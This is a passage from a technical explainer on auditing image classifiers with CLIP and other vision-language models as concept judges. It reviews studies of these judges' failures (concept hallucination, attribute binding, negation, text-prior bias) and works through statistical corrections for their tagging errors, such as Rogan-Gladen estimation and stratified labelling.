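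The table gives the average scores, which appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of cases in which images of a class without the part scored higher on average than images of that class with it. A judge that ignored the part would fail about half the time.

| Dataset | Same class, part present | Same class, part absent | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
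| MonumAI (architectural styles) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (bird species) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On ImageNet, images with the part scored 4.53 points higher than images of another class, but only 0.17 points higher than images of the same class without the part. Almost all of the difference in a cross-class test therefore comes from the class. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this "concept hallucination", meaning that CLIP infers an absent concept from its context.

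The failure rates are based on comparisons of group averages, which vary less than scores for single images. For single images of the same class, the AUROC was 0.550 on MonumAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB. Guessing would give 0.5.

These results may make CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. Each dataset has only nine or ten combinations of classes and part. On CUB, the part labels come from Grounding DINO, which often missed concepts in the Elements test, and wrong labels would push any judge's result towards chance. The images without the part also include many more close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. An auditor could correct for this by comparing images with similar framing, but a score that depends more on the framing than on the wheel is a poor basis for tagging wheels.

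The researchers also tried to remove the context from the score. Their version of CLIP has a vision transformer as its image encoder, which cuts the image into patches and passes information between them through units called attention heads, arranged in layers. The concept score is then a sum:

score = total of the contributions from every layer, head and patch + a small remainder

Their method, CHILI, uses training images where the part's outline is known. It gives more weight to heads whose contributions fall inside the outline and less to the others. The AUROC rose to 0.587 on MonumAI, 0.596 on ImageNet and 0.533 on CUB, which is still too low for an auditor to tag images with the scores. When a concept bottleneck model used the new scores instead of the old ones, its class accuracy changed by less than one point, which is further evidence that class accuracy hardly depends on whether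 the concepts are right.

### CLIP as a labeller of faces and pedestrians

Object parts may be an unusually hard test. *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) tests CLIP on attributes that an auditor of a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars might want, such as age, clothing colour and glasses. All the images show people, so recognising the class "person" doesn't help the judge.

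The table gives results for CelebA, which has more than 200,000 labelled faces. The judge was CLIP ViT-B/32, with several captions per attribute. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct.

| Attribute | Faces that have it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48% | 86% | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 86% | 98% | 74% | 97% |
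| Hat | 4.8% | 74% | 97% | 56% | 96% |
| Bald | 2.2% | 60% | 94% | 19% | 93% |
| Goatee | 6.3% | 30% | 94% | 26% | 90% |
| Beard | 16.5% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 84% |

CLIP is a usable judge of smiles and glasses, but it finds only one beard in ten. Although its accuracy for beards is similar, at 84%, answering "no beard" for every face would give 83.5%.

Baldness is a harder concept to audit because it is rare. A specificity of 94% would be adequate for a common attribute, but there are about 44 faces with hair for every bald one. The 6% of faces with hair that CLIP flags by mistake therefore far outnumber the bald people it finds, and four out of five images in the "bald" slice would show someone with hair. To correct the accuracy gap, an auditor needs to know how common the concept is as well as the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

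Even in this test, some of CLIP's success with beards or baldness could come from recognising men. Nearly everyone with a beard is a man, and CLIP recognised men in CelebA with 99% accuracy. A stricter test would compare men with and without beards.

The same judge was less accurate on pedestrians. Gannamaneni and colleagues also cut out 19,090 pedestrians from images made with Carla, a driving simulator, along with 60 from real photographs of city streets and 63 from real photographs of railways. The accuracy for gender was 99% on the celebrity faces, 71% on the simulated pedestrians, 92% on the real ones from city streets and 89% on those from railways. For age, it fell from 86% on the faces to 59% in the simulator. The celebrity faces are large and clear, whereas pedestrians are often small, partly hidden or badly lit, and the simulated ones also look artificial. Anyone who had validated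 the judge only on CelebA would have overestimated its accuracy on pedestrians.

The results for real pedestrians are less certain than the others because the numbers are small and the two human observers judged whether CLIP's answers were plausible instead of labelling the images independently. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that this method was lenient.

They conclude from these tests that, as a rule of thumb, CLIP does better on attributes that people are likely to mention in captions. Many captions mention glasses, but presumably few mention a person's trousers.

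### When a colour belongs to the wrong part

Trousers were CLIP's worst category. In the simulated images, it named the colour correctly for 45% of shirts but only 17% of trousers, with eight trouser colours to choose from. It recognised blue, the most common trouser colour, 6% of the time. Its answers for trousers closely followed its answers for shirts, with a correlation of 0.90 for the colours on both lists. On the real photographs, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.79. CLIP seems to have given the dominant colour in the image as its answer for both garments.

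Linking a property to the right object or part is called attribute binding. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure with birds. CLIP tended to attribute a bird's main colour to its other parts, so a red bird with black wings might score highly for red wings.

Researchers compared CLIP's concept scores with labels for expert-defined concepts, and trained a linear classifier to predict an image's class from the same scores.

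| Dataset | Number of concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 312 | 24.4% | 75.8% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 49.0% | 90.1% |
| RIVAL10 | 18 | 58.9% | 95.6% |

The concept accuracies are low, even though the tests pooled images from different classes, which should have made the task easier. The accuracies are hard to compare across datasets because the concepts differ in number and difficulty.

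Selvaraj and colleagues then added a small trainable layer to CLIP and trained it on a few concept-labelled images per class. Concept accuracy rose to 63.5% on CUB, 81.1% on AwA2 and 77.5% on RIVAL10. Auditors should be careful with this remedy, because the training also rewards the layer for giving similar concept scores to images of the same class and different scores to images of different classes. That could teach the judge to infer an image's concepts from its class, and pooled accuracy would not reveal it.

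Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that binding fails because CLIP represents an image as a single vector and compares it by cosine similarity. Their argument begins with an image of two objects. Its vector should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from all others, and the best position for that is in the direction of their sum. Adding a colour to an object should move its vector a little towards the colour's text vector:

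red car = (1 − δ) × car + p × red

black ball = (1 − δ) × ball + q × black

Here δ is a small number, and p and q are the sizes of the two shifts. They assume that each colour is equally close to both objects, so p and q stay the same if the colours change places. An image with a red car and a black ball then has a vector in the direction of

(1 − δ) × (car + ball) + p × red + q × black

and an image with a black car and a red ball has exactly the same one. No caption could get a higher score with one image than with the other.

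The argument depends on the first step. Matching an image to the right objects requires only that their scores be higher than those of absent objects, and many positions besides the sum would satisfy that. An encoder could add a small component that records which colour belongs to which object. The proof therefore explains why a single vector tends to lose this information but doesn't show that every encoder of this kind must lose it.

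The same paper has test results for real models. The table shows each model's accuracy in choosing the right caption or description. CLEVR-bind and NCD test whether the model matches a colour to the right object, WhatsUp tests spatial relations, and NegBench, used here with COCO photographs, tests negation.

| Model | CLEVR-bind | NCD | WhatsUp | NegBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.2% | 71.3% | 31.9% | 39.2% |
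| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.2% | 63.1% | 30.5% | 41.5% |
| NegCLIP | 21.8% | 79.2% | 33.2% | 31.4% |
| SigLIP | 13.3% | 53.6% | 26.0% | 26.3% |
| Similarity grid | 39.9% | 95.7% | 63.7% | 48.6% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

NegCLIP is CLIP trained further on deliberately confusing captions, and SigLIP is similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss. Kang and colleagues propose the similarity grid as a remedy. It compares every word of the caption with every patch of the image and passes the similarities to a small network. That network reaches 95.7% on NCD without receiving the image or text themselves, which means that CLIP's encoders keep much of the information about which colour goes where and that the single score discards it. The comparison isn't quite even, since the small network was trained on captions made for this kind of task.

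An auditor can avoid some binding problems by asking simpler questions. If the concept is "blue trousers", the auditor can have the judge score an image that contains only the trousers, so that it can't mistake a shirt's colour for theirs. This requires a reliable way to find the trousers, which would need its own test.

### Negation and wording

In an audit, the absence of a concept matters as much as its presence. NegBench suggests that captions such as "a truck without snow" are an unreliable way to test for absence. CLIP chose the correct caption only about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% that guessing would give.

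Kang and colleagues trace this to the geometry as well. They argue that a caption and its negation should be as far apart as possible, which would make the vector for "not a cat" the exact opposite of the vector for "a cat". Yet "not a cat" and "not a dog" are both true of nearly everything, so their vectors should be closer together than those for "a cat" and "a dog". Reversing both vectors cannot achieve this, because

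(−cat) · (−dog) = cat · dog

In practice, the auditor can avoid this problem by keeping negation out of the caption. The auditor scores "snow" and treats a low score as absence, just as Con_spec handles "not" outside the captions.

Gannamaneni and colleagues show how badly the wording of captions can affect the judge's accuracy. In their simplest set-up, each attribute had one caption for its presence and one for its absence, such as "a photo of a person not wearing eyeglasses". With these captions, CLIP flagged a goatee on 37% of the faces that had one and on 46% of those that did not, which is worse than chance.

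They then used several captions for each side. They turned the image's similarities to the separate captions into probabilities and averaged those instead of the text vectors, which gives more influence to the captions that fit the image best. The false flags for goatees fell from 46% to 6%, but sensitivity also fell, from 37% to 30%. For eyeglasses, sensitivity rose from 55% to 86%. The wording and number of captions also changed, so the improvement may not come from the averaging alone.

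Adding captions can also change what a concept means. For pale skin, the additional captions included words such as "sickly". The judge's sensitivity rose from 41% to 81%, but its specificity fell from 86% to 54%, so it classified nearly half of the faces without pale skin as pale.

To test whether better wording could have helped, Gannamaneni and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors with the correct labels for "pale". The classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly either. An auditor can run this check, like the one for a disputed mapped score, whenever a concept fails its validation. If the trained classifier does much better than the captions, the auditor should look for better captions or use that classifier instead. Otherwise, the problem is probably in the image vectors or the labels.

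### Judges that answer in words

Generative VLMs do not have to compress the comparison into one cosine similarity, which might make them better judges. But they have also learned from a great deal of text what things usually look like, and their answers may reflect that instead of the image.

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with altered versions of familiar images. The researchers added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, a star to a flag or a row to a chessboard, then asked the models to count the legs, stripes, stars or rows. They also included optical illusions and grids with one cell that broke the pattern. People checked the generated images and rejected the unclear ones. The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

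All five models answered every question about the original images correctly. On the altered images, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and only 2.12% on questions about the animals' legs. About 76% of all answers would have been right for the original version.

A yes-or-no question is closer to what an audit needs. Vo and colleagues also asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models said yes to all the original images but correctly said no to only 25.11% of the altered ones, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of about 25%. An auditor who tested them on ordinary photographs would have found few if any errors, because nearly every dog in them has four legs. The validation therefore needs enough exceptions in each class, such as trucks without visible wheels.

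The models' errors do not seem to come mainly from their image encoders. A linear classifier trained on features from such encoders reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting task, so the features did contain information about the extra leg. Removing the background raised the models' mean accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, which suggests that the familiar setting made them more likely to give the usual answer. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference.

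Written text in an image can make the problem worse. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to the altered images, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. CLIP's typographic bias creates a similar risk, even though "text" did badly as a concept on RIVAL10. An auditor whose images contain labels, logos or captions can mask the writing in a sample of them and check whether the judge's answers change.

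These figures have two limitations. Counting is harder than saying whether there is snow in the background, so the 17% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the same models would tag most concepts. The five models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released several newer ones. Vo and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later that year, but those are no longer recent either.

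Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, examined how the usual answer wins. Their models had to fill a gap in a caption, for example "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for a photograph in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. Without the image, a model may well guess volleyball. For each caption, they measured how strongly the text alone favours the wrong word:

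strength of the expectation = P(model's guess) / (P(model's guess) + P(correct word))

They also asked separate questions about the image, including whether soccer was being played and whether the women were playing it. Other questions contained a false suggestion, such as that the women were playing volleyball.

When a model kept its wrong guess after seeing the image, it usually still recognised the soccer. Across four models, accuracy on that question was between 64% and 93%, but accuracy on the false suggestions was only 16% to 30%. Even when the image had corrected the guess, accuracy on the false suggestions was just 53% to 61%. A judge like this would have good sensitivity and poor specificity, since it tends to agree that a plausible concept is present. The auditor can test for this by asking about concepts that would fit the scene but are absent from it.

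Sometimes a model answered all of these questions correctly and still completed the caption with the wrong word. This was more common when the text created a very strong expectation, and completion accuracy fell by 1.8 to 7.8 points. Some of these comparisons have only about 50 captions on one side, so a single drop could be due to chance, though all five models showed one. Small changes in wording could also change the word a model filled in, such as replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her", even though both phrases describe the same picture.

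Fang and colleagues tested only open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. They report that the bias is harder to observe in stronger models when the conflict between text and image is simple, and they recommend testing those models on ambiguous or incomplete evidence. This gives some reason to expect a current large model to do better than the 2025 figures suggest. The auditor has to measure how much better it does on a particular concept, and repeat the measurement whenever the provider replaces the model.

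### Judging images of people

If the images show people, a judge may treat the same visible concept differently depending on who is in the picture. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied the associations that CLIP and two similar models have with six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. In one experiment, they computed the following for each face:

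association = (mean similarity to 25 positive words − mean similarity to 25 negative words) / standard deviation of all 50 similarities

They then had the model retrieve the 500 sentences closest to the same face. Each sentence was built around a single word, and they averaged people's ratings of how positive those words were. Across 114 similar analyses, the association in the vectors and the bias in the retrieved items had an average correlation of 0.83. The correlation was stronger in larger and better-performing models, so a more accurate judge isn't necessarily fairer.

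A high correlation is partly expected, because both numbers come from the same cosine similarities. It means that a face whose vector is closer to negative words will also retrieve more negative text. The correlation does not measure the size of the difference between groups or show that CLIP makes more mistakes about one group's glasses or hats.

The result is a strong reason for auditors to avoid concepts that contain a value judgement, such as "friendly" or "unprofessional". People may also disagree on the correct labels for these. For visible concepts, the auditor should report sensitivity and specificity for each group of people. If the judge detects smiles more easily on women than on men, the "smiling" slice will contain too many women, and a classifier that does worse on women will appear to do worse on smiling people.

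The group labels should come from a source other than the judge. CLIP was only 73% accurate at identifying the skin colour of the simulated pedestrians. Ghate and colleagues used photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

### Judging medical images

CLIP may perform poorly on medical images, and even a specialised model may not be good enough. Selvaraj and colleagues tested PLIP, a version of CLIP for pathology, on the visible attributes of white blood cells. Its accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 66.1% for an ordinary network trained on labelled cells.

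Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, used the general version of CLIP to describe what separates benign from malignant images. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors and then approximated its weights with the text vectors of 14 adjectives, such as "round", "dark" and "coarse":

classifier's weights ≈ β₁ × round + β₂ × dark + … + β₁₄ × coarse

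A positive β means the word is associated with a malignant diagnosis. For breast masses, the words most strongly associated with malignant images were "asymmetric" and "large", and those for benign images were "round" and "symmetric", which agrees with what doctors look for. For skin lesions, "coarse" was associated with melanoma, as expected, but "asymmetric" was associated with benign lesions, although asymmetry is a well-known warning sign of melanoma.

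The weighted sum of words is a very poor approximation of the classifier's weights. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.11 for breast masses and 0.10 for skin lesions, so the words account for about 1% of the squared length of the weight vector. With vectors of 512 or 768 numbers, as CLIP's vision-transformer versions commonly have, 14 random directions would be expected to give a similarity of about 0.14 to 0.17. The plausible words may therefore describe very little of what the classifier does.

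Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the words helped people without medical training classify skin lesions. Twelve participants sorted images of lesions into benign and malignant, then sorted the same images again after reading the top three words for each diagnosis. Their average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%. The words may have helped, but some of the improvement could come from practice, because no comparison group repeated the task without the words.

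An auditor can also use the method to look for a suspected shortcut by adding a word for it to the list. To check for sex bias, the auditor could add "female" and see whether it receives a large weight. The weight would be informative only if CLIP's score for "female" distinguishes female from male patients on these images. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, so the auditor can test this separately on the benign and the malignant images without new labels.

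## How the judge's errors distort the result and how to correct it

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 photographs of trucks, 20% of them with snow, and wants to know whether snow makes a classifier less accurate. The classifier is right on 70% of the photographs with snow and 90% of those without, so the true accuracy gap is 20 percentage points.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
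| Snow | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| No snow | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| All photographs | 8,600 | 1,400 | 10,000 |

The auditor has class labels and can see the bottom row, but does not know which photographs show snow. The auditor must use the judge's flags instead, so the resulting gap depends on which photographs the judge gets wrong.

### Errors that shrink the gap

If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% whether the classifier is right or wrong, the judge's errors do not depend on the classifier's.

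| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, snow | 1,120 | 480 | |
| Flagged, no snow | 720 | 80 | |
| **All flagged** | 1,840 | 560 | 76.67% |
| Unflagged, snow | 280 | 120 | |
| Unflagged, no snow | 6,480 | 720 | |
| **All unflagged** | 6,760 | 840 | 88.95% |

The reported gap is 12.3 points instead of 20. The classifier does well on the third of flagged photographs that show no snow, which raises the accuracy of the "snow" slice. The snowy photographs that the judge missed lower the accuracy of the other slice.

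Two numbers determine how much the gap shrinks. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged images that show the concept, also called precision. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged images that do not show it:

PPV = 1,600 / 2,400 = 0.667

NPV = 7,200 / 7,600 = 0.947

Let A be the accuracy on images with the concept and B the accuracy on images without it. If the judge's errors do not depend on the classifier's, each slice is a simple mixture:

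accuracy on flagged images = PPV × A + (1 − PPV) × B

accuracy on unflagged images = NPV × B + (1 − NPV) × A

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

reported gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (B − A)

Here the factor is 0.667 + 0.947 − 1 = 0.614, and 0.614 × 20 = 12.3.

The factor depends on how common the concept is as well as on the judge. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for the PPV of a medical test, which also applies to a judge:

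PPV = sensitivity × share / (sensitivity × share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share))

If only 2% of the trucks were in snow, the same judge would have a PPV of 0.14, and a true gap of 20 points would appear as 2.7 points. CLIP's results for baldness in CelebA imply that the measured gap would be about 0.18 times the true gap. An auditor who used those tags could measure a 20-point gap as less than 4 points and dismiss it as noise.

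Errors of this kind can't create a gap, and they reverse one only if the judge does worse than chance. If the auditor could be sure that the two models' errors were independent, they could treat a reported gap as a cautious estimate of the true one.

### A real gap that disappears

Now suppose many of the difficult photographs were taken at dusk. The classifier often fails on them, and the judge often misses the snow in them. The judge's sensitivity is 95% on photographs the classifier gets right and 45% on those it gets wrong, while the judge's specificity is 90% on both.

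| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, snow | 1,330 | 270 | |
| Flagged, no snow | 720 | 80 | |
| **All flagged** | 2,050 | 350 | 85.42% |
| Unflagged, snow | 70 | 330 | |
| Unflagged, no snow | 6,480 | 720 | |
| **All unflagged** | 6,550 | 1,050 | 86.18% |

The classifier still gets 30% of the snowy trucks wrong, but the reported gap is only 0.8 points. More than half of those mistakes are now counted in the slice without snow.

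An ordinary validation of the judge would not reveal the problem. The judge finds 1,600 of the 2,000 snowy trucks and wrongly flags 800 of the 8,000 others, so its overall sensitivity and specificity are still 80% and 90%. An auditor who divided the reported gap by 0.614 to undo the shrinkage would get 1.2 points.

### A gap that does not exist

False flags can do the opposite. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate with or without snow, but fog causes some of its errors and the judge sometimes mistakes fog for snow. Suppose also that the judge's sensitivity is 80%, and its specificity is 95% on images the classifier gets right and 70% on images it gets wrong.

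| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, snow | 1,440 | 160 | |
| Flagged, no snow | 360 | 240 | |
| **All flagged** | 1,800 | 400 | 81.82% |
| Unflagged, snow | 360 | 40 | |
| Unflagged, no snow | 6,840 | 560 | |
| **All unflagged** | 7,200 | 600 | 92.31% |

The audit reports a gap of 10.5 points for snow, although snow has no effect on this classifier. Undoing the shrinkage would make the result worse. With an overall specificity of 92.5%, the shrinkage factor is 0.676, and dividing by it would increase the gap to 15.5 points. A developer might then collect photographs of snowy trucks, which would not fix the classifier's problem with fog.

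These rates are invented, but it is realistic for the two models' errors to be dependent. On the images that Hu and colleagues' ResNet18 misclassified, CLIP's error rate was about nine times its average. Those were errors about classes, and errors about concepts could overlap more or less.

### The same problem in lending

Regulators faced this problem before anyone used a VLM as a judge. Some US lenders are not allowed to ask applicants about race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that this method supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and investigates why the racial gaps it found appeared too large.

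One of their examples has 100 applicants from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. Seventy of the advantaged applicants live in a high-income neighbourhood, and 70 of the disadvantaged ones live in a low-income neighbourhood. The lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a difference of 40 points. If the auditor guesses each applicant's group from the neighbourhood, the estimated rates become 100% and 0%. The auditor guesses wrong for 60 people, who are exactly the disadvantaged applicants who got loans and the advantaged ones who did not.

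A judge that infers snow from mountains would make the same kind of error if the classifier did badly on trucks in the mountains.

Chen and colleagues propose using probabilities instead of a firm guess. An applicant from the high-income area counts as 0.7 of an advantaged applicant and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. In this example, the method gives exactly 70% and 30% because approval does not depend on race within either neighbourhood.

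In another of their examples, the lender favours disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood. The true difference is 10 points, but the firm guess gives 46 and the weighted method gives about 18. Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted method's error comes from any link between group and outcome that remains among people with the same estimated probability.

To use CLIP this way, an auditor could measure, on labelled images, what share of those with a given concept score show snow. The method would still fail if, among images with the same score, the classifier did worse on those with snow. On real mortgage data, firm guesses mostly exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the cut-off, while the weighted method tended to understate it.

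### Correcting the counts

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the usual correction from the two ways in which a test can come out positive. In terms of a judge,

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

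The auditor applies this separately to the photographs that the classifier got right and those that it got wrong. With the independent judge from the first example,

right: (1,840 / 8,600 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 16.3%, or 1,400 snowy trucks

wrong: (560 / 1,400 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 42.9%, or 600 snowy trucks

accuracy with snow = 1,400 / (1,400 + 600) = 70%

The remaining 7,200 right and 800 wrong photographs give 90% without snow, so the correction recovers the true gap of 20 points.

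It also works when the judge's errors depend on the classifier's, provided that the auditor uses the correct rates for each group. Among the photographs that the classifier got wrong at dusk and elsewhere in the second example, the judge flagged 350 of 1,400. Its sensitivity there is 0.45, so

(350 / 1,400 − 0.1) / (0.45 + 0.9 − 1) = 42.9%

This again gives 600 snowy trucks. The same calculation gives a gap of zero in the fog example. Using the judge's overall rates would again give the wrong answers of 1.2 and 15.5 points.

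*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) treats group comparisons as a problem of quantification, which means estimating how many members of a set have a property without having to classify each member correctly. The corrected audit can likewise estimate how many of the mistakes are snowy trucks, but it cannot identify which photographs show them.

A total can also be accurate even when many of the tags are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations made by language models, describes a judge that made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. Because these partly cancelled out, they changed the estimated rate by only 4 points. An auditor who wants example photographs for a developer still has to inspect them.

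### A correction tested on CLIP's tags

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds such a correction into a search for weak slices. CLIP tags each image for a fixed list of attributes, and an algorithm called SliceLine ranks single attributes and pairs of attributes by the audited model's error rate and the size of the slice.

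Their correction uses predictive values instead of sensitivity and specificity:

error with concept = (NPV × error on flagged − (1 − PPV) × error on unflagged) / (PPV + NPV − 1)

In the independent snow example, the error rates are 23.3% on flagged photographs and 11.1% on unflagged ones, and the formula correctly gives 30%.

The full formula has two more terms, for cases where the judge's errors depend on the classifier's. One uses the difference between the classifier's error rate on concept images that the judge missed (82.5% in the dusk example) and its error rate on those that the judge found (16.9%). Gannamaneni and colleagues sometimes found such differences in their data, but they left the terms out of their search because estimating them would take too much human work, especially for pairs of attributes.

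One test applied the search to an image network that had to recognise the people in CelebA as persons. The network was right on 94.44% of the faces, but hats often led it to label the image as an object. All seven top slices in the corrected search involved hats. The table compares the network's error rate as measured with CLIP's tags, with the correction, and with the human labels.

| Slice | From CLIP's tags | Corrected | From human labels |
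|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no eyeglasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Hat, no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

CLIP's tags made every slice look better than it was. The correction reduced the average error in these figures from about 16 points to 10, but it overshot in six of the seven slices. For people with a hat who were not smiling, the corrected figure was further from the truth than the original. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that for safety it is better to overestimate a weakness than underestimate it. That is reasonable for deciding where to look, but an auditor who publishes an accuracy gap needs the number to be right.

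The correction also helped to reject findings. Without it, the top slice was people with hats and pale skin, an attribute that CLIP recognises badly. The corrected search discarded this slice because PPV + NPV − 1 was too close to zero.

Another test of the method used artificial tables with 200,000 rows, where the tags could be made as bad as needed. With poor tags, the uncorrected search found only a few of the weak slices. A list that combined corrected and uncorrected results found most of them, along with some false ones. The artificial tags were not designed to depend on the classifier's errors, so this test provides little evidence about the dusk and fog examples.

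### Why a correction can be worse than none

Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images for each attribute of the pedestrians in three driving and railway datasets. In BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, 71% of the pedestrians that CLIP tagged as blurry were blurry, and 48% of those it tagged as sharp were sharp. The factor is therefore 0.71 + 0.48 − 1 = 0.19. Because each percentage is based on 60 images, the factor's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.36. Dividing an observed gap by a factor in this range could make the gap about 3 to 50 times as large.

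The snow example has the same problem. Suppose the auditor estimates the judge's 45% sensitivity from only 30 snowy trucks that the classifier got wrong. The 95% interval is about 27% to 63%. Even if every other number were exactly right, the corrected gap could range from 10 to 45 points.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that, for language-model judges, the standard error of the Rogan-Gladen estimate grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In a test where that denominator was about 0.44, a competing method that learned to predict human labels from the judge's scores had confidence intervals one-ninth as wide as Rogan-Gladen's.

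But the competing method was off by up to 14 points when positive cases were more or less common in the labelled sample than in the test data, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed within about 0.7 points on average. An auditor may face the same choice, because the predictive values in Gannamaneni and colleagues' formula change when snow becomes more common, whereas sensitivity and specificity can stay the same.

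Very small samples can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. An auditor can see that a negative rate is wrong, but can't tell from a plausible rate alone that it is based on equally few labels.

The confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that most commonly used intervals treat both as exactly known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for this uncertainty but performs poorly.

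Simulation is a practical alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for a language model that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the papers, drew new values for both rates and applied the correction. They took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. An auditor can resample photographs in the same way, drawing separate rates for those the classifier got right and those it got wrong.

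Adding more labels does not help if the labelled sample comes from the wrong population. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction separately to two conditions in a test of language models and got an interval for the difference from −14.6 to +19.7 points. A larger labelled sample would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have assumed that the judge's error rates were the same in the labelled sample and the target data. In the truck audit, error rates measured on daytime photographs might not apply to photographs taken at dusk.

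### How many photographs people have to label

The auditor needs to know how the judge behaves on snowy trucks that the classifier got wrong, and there are few of them. Of 500 photographs drawn at random, about 100 show snow, and the classifier gets about 30 of those wrong:

500 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 30

Most of the labelling would go into photographs of trucks without snow that the classifier got right. As with a rare concept, the auditor should instead sample separately from different groups of photographs (stratified sampling). The classifier's result and the judge's flag are already known for every photograph, so the auditor can use them to define four groups without extra labelling.

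For the judge in the dusk example, people might label 125 photographs from each group. The table gives the expected results after weighting by group size.

| Group | Photographs | Share with snow | Estimated number with snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, flagged | 2,050 | 64.9% | 1,330 |
| Right, unflagged | 6,550 | 1.1% | 70 |
| Wrong, flagged | 350 | 77.1% | 270 |
| Wrong, unflagged | 1,050 | 31.4% | 330 |

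This gives 1,400 snowy trucks that the classifier got right and 600 that it got wrong, so the estimated accuracy is again 70%. The calculation does not need a separate sensitivity or specificity, and doesn't assume that the two models' errors are independent.

The next table shows what 500 labels achieve under three sampling plans. The margins are approximate 95% margins for the 20-point gap.

| Sampling plan | Misclassified trucks with snow | Margin |
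|---|---|---|
| 500 at random, without using the judge | 30 | ±9.4 points |
| 250 right and 250 wrong, without using the judge | 107 | ±7.5 points |
| 125 from each of the four groups | 136 | ±5.3 points |

A random sample would need about 1,560 labels to match the precision of ±5.3 points. The judge can therefore reduce the labelling to about a third, even though an auditor who relied on its flags would miss almost all of the gap.

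The margin of ±5.3 is slightly optimistic because only one or two of the 125 photographs in the "right, unflagged" group would show snow, and each one represents about 52 others. The auditor can move labels to that group if the first results suggest that it contributes most of the uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a similar method for the Rogan-Gladen correction, using early results to decide how to divide the remaining labels, though it was designed for language-model judges.

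The labeling work grows with the number of concepts. One photograph can receive labels for snow, rust and mud at once, but the four groups are different for each concept. An auditor with a long list should probably use the judge's uncorrected flags to choose a few candidates and collect labels for those. It makes sense to add any concept for which a missed weakness would be dangerous, even if its reported gap is small, because errors like those in the dusk example can hide a serious weakness.

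### Combining many flags with a few labels

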